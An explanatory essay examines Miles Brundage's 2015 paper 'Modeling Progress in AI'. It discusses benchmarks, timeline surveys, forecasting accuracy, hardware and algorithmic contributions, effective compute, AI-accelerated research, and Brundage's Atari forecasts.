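# Miles Brundage's "Modeling Progress in AI" and the measurement of AI progress along several dimensions

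## The argument for modelling AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved for decades, unevenly and on many tasks, and researchers track this progress in several ways. Most often they compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed tests with scoring rules. People more interested in the future tend to ask experts what year machines will match humans. A more ambitious approach is to build an AI progress model, which is an account of how performance changes over time and what drives the change.

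Miles Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* is a short paper calling for models of this kind. Brundage, then at Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes, posted it in December 2015. He wrote it for "AI, Ethics, and Society", a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016.

Brundage complained that people on all sides of two debates of the time relied on assumptions about how AI improves, but rarely stated them clearly enough for anyone to check. One debate was about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly become more intelligent, perhaps by improving themselves. The other was about how many jobs machines would take.

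"Modeling Progress in AI" describes in words what a model of AI progress ought to contain but doesn't build one, and it has no equations, dataset or forecast. Brundage calls the project a research program. He writes of a "general framework" and, in passing, of a "dimension of AI progress", but the label "multidimensional framework" came later.

The argument for modelling AI progress rests roughly on three premises, which differ considerably in quality. The first is that tests of AI measure where the field stands but not how it got there. The second is that survey respondents are asked for a single date that may not mean much. The third is that, in forecasting generally, numbers and models have a better record than opinion. The conclusion is that researchers should model AI progress over time and include its causes in the model.

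### Tests as snapshots

Brundage relied on José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, for his picture of AI testing. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) distinguished task-oriented evaluation, which tests a system on one specific job, from ability-oriented evaluation, which tests a wider capacity, such as vision, that many jobs draw on. The difference is one of degree, since a tester can widen a class of tasks step by step. He also pointed out that one may learn little about a machine from its score on a task, because engineers build a great deal of knowledge of the task into a specialised system. One could fairly say that the research team behind the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer.

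Brundage suggested arranging the two kinds of test in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, abilities in the middle and single tasks at the bottom. He could not find an account of how the layers fit together or what raises scores. He called the existing work "static" because it measured a particular system or capability at one moment and offered no principled way to extrapolate. Benchmark designers mostly wanted to spur progress on their own test and had little reason to relate it to anyone else's.

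This is mostly right, though "static" is a little unfair. A benchmark that people run every year yields a time series, which is enough to draw a trend line. But the trend line doesn't show why scores rose, because it looks the same whether chips got faster or more people worked on the problem. The evaluators also didn't promise a forecast. Hernández-Orallo says the purpose of testing is to certify and foster progress.

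Like Brundage, Forbus (2016) argued separately, in *Software Social Organisms*, that no single test could measure progress, and proposed several dimensions, including the range of domains a system can tackle and the ways it can interact with people. The distinction between tasks and abilities is still in use. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, warns that testers who test only tasks may record isolated successes and miss whether a system copes when conditions change.

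### The year of human-level AI

By 2015 there were at least nine surveys on the future of AI, and they typically asked when "human-level AI" would arrive. Brundage objected to this target because machines already far exceeded people in some areas and fell well short in others, so there may be no single moment when they draw level. The progress that matters for jobs can also fall short of human level, go past it, or have little to do with it. For example, a machine could put translators out of work even if it couldn't load a dishwasher.

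The answers to these surveys don't inspire much confidence. *A summary of AI surveys*, by AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on AI forecasts, includes a 1972 survey of 67 people whose median answer was fifty years, or 2022. In interviews from 2011 and 2012, 37 respondents put even odds on 2035. In seven surveys covered by AI Impacts' later *AI Timeline Surveys*, the median year for a 50% chance fell between 2035 and 2050. In an eighth, from 2016, it ranged from 2056 to at least 2106, depending on how the organisers framed the question. AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* describes one such framing effect. People's answers imply earlier dates when they are asked in what year the chance will reach 50% than when they are asked what the chance is by a given year.

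*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would arrive. When dates after 2100 are excluded, the experts' predictions have a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. Over a third of all the predictions put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

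This is strong evidence that people are bad at answering the question, but Brundage's objection was that the question itself was a poor one. *AI Progress Estimate*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, illustrates Brundage's point better. Hanson asked experts how far their subfields had come towards human ability in twenty years. They answered around 5 to 10% of the way, and he concluded that at that pace there was probably at least a century to go. (At 10% per twenty years, the remaining 90% takes 180 years.) The calculation works only if progress in each subfield can be measured on a single scale, with human ability at 100%, and if the pace never changes.

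Forecasts of dates are still useful. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion may care about when AI will cross a particular threshold, such as being able to do the work of AI researchers. Survey designers have also learned to define their terms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for "artificial general intelligence" from an expert panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The institute defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The forecast is still a single date, but the definition specifies occupations, tasks and a cost limit, which answers much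 of the objection.

### How good is the forecasting evidence?

Brundage also wrote that quantitative technology forecasts generally do better than qualitative ones, citing a 2012 study by Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, for the US Department of Defense. For AI in particular, he wrote, predictions from models do better than predictions from intuition, citing Armstrong and colleagues.

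For the 2012 study, analysts pulled 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A journal article from the same research group, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), gives a more mixed picture than Brundage's one-line summary. It found that quantitative methods were more accurate overall and better at predicting when events would happen, but that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen at all.

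For the long run the evidence gets thinner. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, on subjects from population to space technology. She counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast had three years' grace each way. For the main methods she found:

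| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate | Average error in years, where the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 7.3 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10.1 |

Expert forecasts did very badly in the table, but it's hard to know whether this shows a weakness of experts or of a single source. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a report that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, published in 1964, and some were very odd. One predicted that soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The gap between quantitative and qualitative trends was not statistically significant, and Mullins could not find any combination of attributes that predicted accuracy.

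Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned this follow-up for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was unimpressed by this whole line of work. In Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he complains that old forecasts are often too vague to judge, that hardly any state a degree of confidence, and that very few studies can isolate what made a forecast accurate. He also found the "random guess" baselines unconvincing. Mullins used one of these baselines, 21%, to conclude that forecasts beat guessing.

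The evidence that models predict AI progress better than intuition does is weaker still. Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous predictions, of which the most relevant is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book about the decades ahead. Nine volunteers assessed 172 of its statements about 2009 and rated 42% of them true or weakly true, whereas Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model probably deserves more attention than his subjective judgement. That seems sensible, but he is only one forecaster, and nobody knows how many of those statements a well-read person would have got right in 1999. Armstrong and colleagues also drew on an older literature in which simple formulas outperform expert judgement. This is stronger evidence, but formulas, like experts, have to be fitted to past cases, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves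 say that AI prediction offers almost no feedback.

### From trend lines to causes

Even if the premise holds, it doesn't establish the conclusion, because the method that did well in these studies was mostly trend extrapolation. Brundage wanted a model with explicit drivers, including hardware, algorithms, human effort and data. The closest thing to his proposal in the 2018 table is *The Limits to Growth*, a computer simulation of how population, industry and resources affect one another. It is counted under "models", which did no better than trend lines on success and only slightly better on timing. Kurzweil's record supports the proposal even less. His success came from extending exponential trends in computing, while Armstrong and colleagues judged his causal theory, a "Law of Accelerating Returns" meant to explain the speeding up of everything from evolution to microchips, "almost certainly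 in error".

Including causes in a forecast may not make it more accurate. A forecaster who explains AI progress by hardware then has to forecast hardware, and every further driver adds another guess. A second reason is the distinction Armstrong and colleagues draw between grind and insight. Output follows input fairly predictably when steady work and resources are enough, but measuring the inputs is much less help in predicting the date when progress requires a new idea. Armstrong and colleagues still think that the best predictions probably come from well-decomposed models, which supports Brundage.

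The better reasons for building a causal model have little to do with accuracy. A model that includes hardware can at least be used to estimate what would happen if chips stopped getting cheaper, which a trend line can't. Brundage says that prediction isn't the only purpose. Building a model forces people to state their assumptions, and a model that gave a plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate could be useful to policymakers even if it included no dates.

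His conclusion also combines two separable proposals, to model the dynamics of AI progress and to stop looking for a single benchmark. The Pardee Center's *Modeling AI* (2024) adopts only the first. It gives each of several AI technologies an index based on performance, funding and research publications, and projects each index forward at its own rate. In the forecast, general AI arrives when all the indices approach 10, after which the model uses a single "machine IQ" score.

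### States of the art

Brundage lists several levels at which one might model AI progress: one system across many tasks, a range of specialised systems each on its own task, people and machines working together, or the ideas in the research literature. The choice matters for something like customer service. Even if one system handles language impressively and another handles vision, people may not be able to combine them to automate a job that needs both.

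The unit of analysis also matters, because the same vision algorithm may well score higher on the largest computer cluster in the world than on an average consumer computer. The score on the consumer computer is more relevant to someone asking what ordinary users will have, and neither score is the single state of the art in machine vision. Differences in the amount of training data and in how much experts tuned a system by hand raise the same problem. Brundage therefore proposed speaking of "states of the art", in the plural, and stating the conditions behind each result, with numbers where possible.

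This is probably the most useful idea in the paper, and it is easy to adopt. Its drawback is the number of states of the art it produces, since three grades each of hardware, data and human help make 27 for a single task. Brundage's only general rule for choosing among them is that the choice depends on the purpose. Combining results across tasks is also difficult. In the openDemocracy interview *Gains from AI could mean humans live for leisure some day*, he said that new projects were supplying plenty of data on AI progress, but that it was hard to say how much a gain on Atari games should count relative to one in speech recognition. He called the lack of a good framework perhaps the main remaining obstacle to agreement on how fast AI was moving.

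### A measure for science and a measure for employers

The dependence on purpose is clearest with the universal intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ (with bounded total reward), V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more, and every environment counts for something. Brundage admired the measure's rigour and thought it the wrong tool for economics. It rewards generality across environments that no customer will ever pay anyone to work in, while a machine that fits one narrow slice of the world may be very profitable.

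It is also an average, so it hides the failures that employers fear. Hernández-Orallo defines average-case performance as the expected score across tasks, weighted by each task's likelihood, and worst-case performance as the lowest expected score on any task. A system that does 99 of 100 equally likely tasks perfectly and fails the last one completely has an average of 0.99 and a worst case of 0. If no human would make that mistake, a company that wants to avoid lawsuits may keep a human in the job.

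Price matters as well, and so does the labour of adapting a system to each new workplace. If that takes an expert months every time, human-level performance may have little economic effect. Brundage also wanted researchers to study demand, through surveys or experiments on which kinds of machine service people accept and at what price. In the openDemocracy interview he said that people may pay extra for a human, or pass laws that require one. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount, and a year later 14% reported reductions. These figures alone don't show whether the technology or the firms were slower than expected.

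Brundage preferred graded measures to pass-or-fail ones for this kind of foresight. The Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, produces only failures until the first pass, so its results show no trend before then. He pointed to the Lovelace Test 2.0, which scores creativity by degrees, and to the Turing Ratio, which compares machine with human performance and can also measure performance above the human level. Performance above that level matters commercially because customers may start to prefer a machine once it is clearly faster or more reliable than a person.

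Economists had different theories about which jobs were safe from automation. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane thought routine tasks were the most exposed. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne identified social intelligence, creativity, and perception and manipulation as the bottlenecks to automation, though the roboticist Daniela Rus thought some kinds of perception and manipulation were suitable for machines. Brundage objected that each theory assumed a fixed state of the art and projected it onto coming decades, without allowing for better hardware or the difficulty of combining abilities. Combining abilities matters because many jobs are bundles of tasks, a point he took from the economist David Autor. Someone who delivers food may also chat with the customer, so a machine that can only carry the food replaces only part of that job.

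## The variables: hardware, algorithms, human input, data and integration

A model of AI progress needs variables that change the state of the art. Brundage discusses five: hardware, algorithms, human input, training data, and how easily separate abilities combine in one system. A 2018 paper he co-wrote lists eight resources instead. He suggests units for a few of the five variables but doesn't settle on any, and the boundaries between the variables are often unclear.

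### Four links between hardware and software

For Brundage, hardware progress mainly means more computing power for a given price. Software progress means better algorithms and better code for running them. He describes four ways the two interact.

Faster hardware raises the performance that a given algorithm can reach. In deep learning, for example, faster chips let researchers train networks with more parameters (the values adjusted during training) on more data in a reasonable amount of time, and the resulting networks solved harder tasks.

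Software can also make more hardware usable. In 2012, DistBelief spread deep learning across large clusters of computers, and Gorila later did the same for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Without such software, someone training a single network may gain nothing from a thousand extra machines.

A computer can finish the same job sooner if either its hardware becomes faster or the algorithm becomes more efficient, even when the other stays the same.

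Faster hardware lets researchers run more, and more varied, experiments, so they find better algorithms sooner. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress is therefore due to better hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett estimated the compute needed to develop 36 innovations used in the language models LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year. He nevertheless concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which suggests that many useful ideas can still be tested with fairly little compute.

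Brundage wanted scenarios to allow for uncertainty about hardware. One source of uncertainty is how much companies will spend. A company can get ten times the computing power by waiting for better chips or by buying ten times as many. The price of computing reflects only the improvement in chips, so a forecaster also has to predict budgets. Physical work also requires robot sensors and limbs, and their cost may make a machine worth buying only where wages are high.

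### How much of the progress comes from algorithms?

The estimate available to Brundage came from Katja Grace's 2013 study of several domains. She found that algorithmic progress had contributed about 50 to 100% as much to performance as hardware progress. If those were the only two causes, algorithms produced between a third and a half of the total gain.

Researchers now usually express algorithmic gains as savings in compute. If a new method needs a tenth of the training compute to reach the same performance, it is ten times as efficient. Multiplying the compute used by this efficiency gain gives the "effective compute", which is the amount the old method would have needed to match the new method's performance.

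An essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collects estimates of how fast efficiency improves in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Most point to gains of several times a year, but across the studies the error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times. The essayist's own best guess, covering all stages of training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from 2025, has about sixfold.)

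The range is this wide because the data are poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models reach the top of a benchmark before it has produced a long series of results. One common method picks a level of capability and draws a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. Because each line has only a handful of models, this method has produced implausible estimates, as high as 30,000 times a year. The alternative is to fit a statistical model, which requires assumptions. One such study assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. According to Parker Whitfill, correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

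A single comparison may be more convincing than either method. GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute, but the newer model scores substantially higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. From this, Epoch AI estimates an efficiency gain of roughly 2 to 5 times a year. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one test, and developers may have tuned the newer model for tests of this kind.

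AI companies have better data. In December 2026, Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published a curve of pretraining loss for its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, so lower is better. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

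backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning after pretraining. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more. Still, this is strong evidence that raw compute explains less of recent progress than an outsider would have guessed, though it doesn't give a percentage to compare with Grace's.

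Radar Digital also reports scores that show how much capability can change after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The evaluation settings varied, so small differences may not mean much. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from more training.

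### Gains that appear only at scale

All these estimates multiply a number for algorithms by a number for compute. That works if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but for some algorithms the proportion changes with the size of the run.

The best-known case is the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarises experiments from the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 operations, and 28 times as efficient at about 10^17. Extrapolating to the compute of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 91 times.

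When these numbers are used to divide credit between compute and algorithms, the result depends on which change is counted first. Suppose a researcher moves from an LSTM trained with 10^15 operations to a Transformer trained with 10^17. An LSTM would have needed 28 × 10^17 operations to match the result, so effective compute has risen by a factor of 2,800. If the researcher scales up first and then changes the design, compute accounts for a factor of 100 and the algorithm for 28. If the design changes first, the algorithm accounts for a factor of 6 and compute for about 467. Both calculations are correct, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

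The effect may be large over long periods. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the experiments imply a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times, as Epoch AI explains. Most of it comes from just two changes: the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, and a new rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of data. On this account, much of the measured "algorithmic progress" came from companies scaling up a couple of old ideas. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the result requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The gain also works out to only 2.23 times a year, well below the essayist's guess of 10.

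The problem is smaller over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, efficiency has improved by a factor of about 3.3. The company could instead run its 2026 methods at the old scale of 10^25. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that result, the factor is 2.5. Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months, in which case compute grows little between comparisons and the distortion is small.

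Software that makes more hardware usable raises a similar difficulty, because the engineering behind it gets counted as hardware progress. As chips get faster and clusters larger, engineers have to work hard just to keep the same fraction of the hardware busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that an outsider would see steady utilisation and bigger models, and would record high compute growth and no algorithmic progress.

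So the contributions of hardware and algorithms can be separated only for a stated scale and starting point. Without these, a figure such as "algorithms contributed 60%" is close to meaningless. Brundage attached much the same condition to his "states of the art".

### Training data

Brundage says little about data. More data can improve performance, as more hardware can, and data may be plentiful for one economically relevant task and scarce for another. A model of automation should therefore include how much data is available for each task.

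The quality of data matters as well as its availability. The Epoch AI essay argues that better data, rather than better algorithms, may explain most of the measured gains in software efficiency. Developers have moved from uncurated web pages to filtered text and synthetic text written by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train.

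Data is hard to treat as an independent variable because synthetic data depends on earlier models and the compute that ran them. The 3% figure leaves out the teacher model's compute. A model of AI progress that has "data" and "algorithms" as separate inputs will count some gains twice unless it has a rule for such cases. The essayist isn't sure that better data explains all of the progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

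### Human input

People come into Brundage's account as helpers, who get a system to work on a particular task, and as researchers, who invent the algorithms.

Brundage writes that human input is "inversely proportional" to the progress that a performance demonstrates. This is best read as a ranking, in which the system that needed less help represents more progress if two systems perform equally well. Taken literally, it would make progress infinite for a system that needed no help. His example is DQN, a DeepMind program that learned many Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game or telling it which parts of the screen mattered. The helper's level of expertise also matters, so a system that an amateur can apply to a new problem represents more progress than one that needs a graduate student.

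The ranking holds only if other things are equal. Suppose one program reads medical scans alone and is right 90% of the time, while another works with a doctor and the pair are right 97% of the time. The second uses far more human input, but it would be odd to call it a step backwards, since the pair may be doing something neither could do alone. Brundage makes this point himself, and adds that systems people can understand and interact with may be better for society, and that building them takes new algorithms. But new systems seldom match old ones in all of performance, speed, hardware and data, so the condition that other things be equal excludes most real comparisons.

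A chatbot may need no tuning by its user because thousands of people wrote and graded examples during its training. Epoch AI mentions that Surge AI, a supplier of training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. Someone who counts only the human help given during use will record almost none. A fair count would include the earlier work and spread it over everyone who uses the model, but Brundage doesn't say how to do that.

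More human input from researchers should mean faster progress. Brundage suggests measuring this input in quality-adjusted research years, an idea he takes from Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick. A year of work by a very productive researcher would count for more than a year by an average one. He also mentions funding, which modellers of clean energy have used as a proxy for effort. Either measure could be compared with historical rates of progress to see whether they rise and fall together. Funding is easier to count, but it combines salaries with spending on computers. Adjusting for quality risks circularity, because the obvious way to identify good researchers is by the progress they produced.

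### When AI does some of the research

Brundage wrote that humans cause AI progress "for the foreseeable future, at least". By 2026 this was no longer safe to assume.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic. It examined performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

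It seems likely that some acceleration has occurred, but the 80% figure is much less certain because it requires a guess about what would have happened without AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

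Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that share. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes work by people and by AI, and research compute is what a company spends on experiments. In this model, doubling labour alone multiplies the pace by about 1.46, while doubling both doubles it. His argument is that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. Once he allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration drops below 50%.

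METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, since the compute used in a final training run differs from the compute used for experiments. Brundage's point that hardware speeds up the search for algorithms applies here, and it makes the shares ambiguous again. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with that too.

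For a model of AI progress, automation turns human effort from an outside cause into something partly determined by the model's own output. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on a ratio that Davidson calls r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the models he discusses, if hardware stays fixed after AI takes over the research, progress keeps accelerating when r is above 1 and slows from diminishing returns when r is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Gains that appear only at scale make r look too high, because past researchers benefited from growing compute and the automated ones in this scenario would not. Estimating r requires separating the contribution of algorithms from that of compute, and the contribution of people from that of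 machines.

Research years alone would now be misleading. If a laboratory halves its staff and its AI systems do the rest of the work, human input falls but research effort doesn't. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures for this situation, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how the company distributes its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. They don't think any one of these is enough. They also warn against relying on benchmarks of research skill, which mostly test software engineering and leave out choosing what to work on. A high score may not raise productivity much once a system has to fit into a real workplace.

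Their paper proposes measures but doesn't report results. Some companies have begun to publish figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. These figures are close to the data needed to measure Brundage's human-input variable, but they cover only one company at one point in time, and a historical series would require much more.

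Automation also affects the ranking of systems by how much human help they need. A system that once needed an engineer to adapt it may now get that help from another AI system. Human input then falls to nearly nothing, which counts as progress under the rule, but the adaptation still uses compute. It would be more accurate to count all outside help, human or AI, and to record its price.

### Tasks, abilities and integration

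The remaining variable is integration, or how readily separate abilities work together in one system. Brundage included it because people often claimed at the time that the subfields of AI were advancing quickly while general systems were not.

Brundage's hierarchy of tasks, abilities and general intelligence follows the psychologist John Carroll's model of human intelligence, which places broad abilities such as visual processing between test items and a general factor. For AI, Brundage suggests abilities such as language processing, perception, social interaction, high-level cognition and machine learning, each with its own components and measures.

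Brundage admits the list is provisional, since subfields of AI reflect decades of accidental decisions about how to organise research. Machine learning looks especially out of place because it is a method that the other abilities use, so a gain in it will show up in several of them at once.

To get from abilities to whole systems, he borrows an idea from Han van der Maas and colleagues, who in 2006 offered an explanation of why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In their "mutualism" model, abilities help one another to grow, and no single underlying intelligence is needed to produce the pattern. Once growth stops, each ability settles at

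x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

where x_i is the level of ability i, K_i is the level it would reach alone, and M_ij is how much ability j helps it (or hinders it, if negative). The sum runs over all the other abilities.

In a toy case, two abilities would each reach a level of 1 alone. If each helps the other with M = 0.2, the level x of each satisfies x = 1 + 0.2x, so both settle at 1.25. If they interfere with each other, with M = −0.2, both settle at about 0.83. An AI system would fit the positive case if its language and vision abilities improved each other, and the negative case if two of its components worked worse together than apart.

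Brundage describes the idea but gives no equation and no estimates of K or M. The results depend heavily on M. With five abilities that all help one another, each settles at 5 when M = 0.2 and at about 1.67 when M = 0.1. With six abilities and M = 0.2, they never settle at a finite level. A forecaster would need to know the interactions quite precisely for the model to be useful for prediction.

They would also be hard to measure. Two abilities that both score 1.25 might be improving each other, or each might score that high alone. To find out, a researcher could compare systems trained separately on each ability with a third trained on both. But if the combined system has the same number of parameters as each of the others, the two abilities have to share that capacity, and this would look like interference. If it has more, the extra capacity would look like mutual help.

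Large language models raise a more basic doubt about Brundage's model. They learn to translate, write code and hold a conversation largely in the same training process, so developers don't have to combine separate components. K is the level each ability would reach alone, but the developers of these systems never built the abilities separately. Brundage's model fits better where engineers still combine separate parts, as in a robot with a language model, a vision system and a motor controller.

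## Two applications to game-playing systems: the Atari forecasts and the 2018 cost accounting

Brundage applied his ideas to game-playing programs twice. In 2016 and 2017 he extrapolated scores on Atari games, and in 2018 he and five co-authors tried to work out what resources such scores required. The 2018 work is much closer to what he had called for in 2015. The forecasts only extend trend lines and have no variable for hardware, data or human input.

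### The Atari test

The test uses 57 games for the Atari 2600, an old home console. Researchers picked 50 of them at random from 123 that met some practical conditions, such as having a single-player mode (Grace 2020, *Atari early*). A program learns each game from the images on the screen.

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers rescale them:

human-normalised score = 100% × (program's score − random play) / (human tester's score − random play)

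Scores run from 0% for random button-pressing to 100% for matching a professional games tester. The 100% mark is a fairly modest standard. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes, with the sound off. Grace easily found higher scores online for a few of the games, though those players may have had longer to play.

Brundage tracked the best mean and the best median across the games, and thought the median more meaningful because a single very high score can greatly raise the mean. An algorithm that scores 50%, 120% and 4,000% on three games has a mean of 1,390% and a median of 120%. The rules required one algorithm with the same settings for every game, but researchers trained a separate copy on each. So an algorithm could have a median of 150% without any single trained copy being able to play all the games.

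### Extending the line

In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) explains that he kept to short-term forecasts because they give quick feedback and are probably more reliable than long-term ones. In April 2016 he plotted the best scores so far and extended them with a straight line and with an exponential curve. In May he tweeted that the best median score would be around 190–250% by the end of the year. Two papers that DeepMind later submitted to a conference reported medians near the bottom and the top of that range.

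This looks like a success, but that may depend on how much human help one allows. In the 2018 review, Brundage put the best median of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% if researchers tuned the settings for each game. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with a result near 190%. If it is right, though, the forecast was correct for only one of Brundage's "states of the art", the one that allows tuning for each game.

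For the end of 2017, he gave an 80% chance that the best median would be between 300 and 500%, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400 and 500%. He also gave a 60% chance that the best mean would rise from 877% to between 1,500 and 4,000%. As before, he made these forecasts by extending the trends and eyeballing the result.

DeepMind's Ape-X then reached a median of 434%, high enough to meet both of Brundage's median forecasts, and other work reported means above 1,500%. But Ape-X used a great deal of computing power, because it ran many copies of the game-player at once and sent their most useful experiences to a central learner. Brundage had asked Marc Bellemare, who had helped to create the Atari benchmark, to check his grading. Bellemare replied that a comparison with earlier methods would partly measure "the availability of resources to AI researchers". He thought that all three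 forecasts had failed if systems were compared at equal computing power. The best median that Brundage could find with computing power comparable to that of the 2016 papers was 223%, from a system called Rainbow. The systems with the high means had also used more data than usual, 300 million frames of play rather than 100 or 200 million.

Brundage counted the forecasts as true because he had set no limit on compute, and he published the caveat alongside them. That seems fair, but the trend line worked because DeepMind was willing to spend more, and the forecasts did not address spending. In 2015 he had complained that one can't tell from a series of scores what drives it.

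Brundage's forecast about data efficiency was more successful. He gave a 70% chance that some program would match A3C, a 2016 algorithm, with 5% of the data, and he and Bellemare eventually decided that Rainbow had done so. This was hard to judge because they couldn't find a clear figure for how much data A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames, which would put the 5% threshold at 16 million, and thought Rainbow fell just short. He changed his mind after cross-referencing two other papers, which led him to a figure of about a billion frames and a threshold of 50 million.

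### The misses

Four of the 2017 forecasts failed:

- Brundage gave 70% to a score above 120% on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard for programs because they have to explore a great deal before they find any reward. One run of a 2016 system had beaten that mark, but nobody could do it reliably.
- He gave 70% to a "really impressive" result in transfer learning, where a system uses what it learned on one task to do another. Sebastian Ruder, a specialist he consulted, saw significant progress but no single achievement that experts would agree on.
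- He gave 60% to speech recognition being essentially solved, meaning better than human results on most recognised benchmarks. Accents, noise and several people talking at once still defeated the systems.
- He gave 60% to deep learning featuring in one of the top three programs at an annual StarCraft tournament. The program that came fourth used it.

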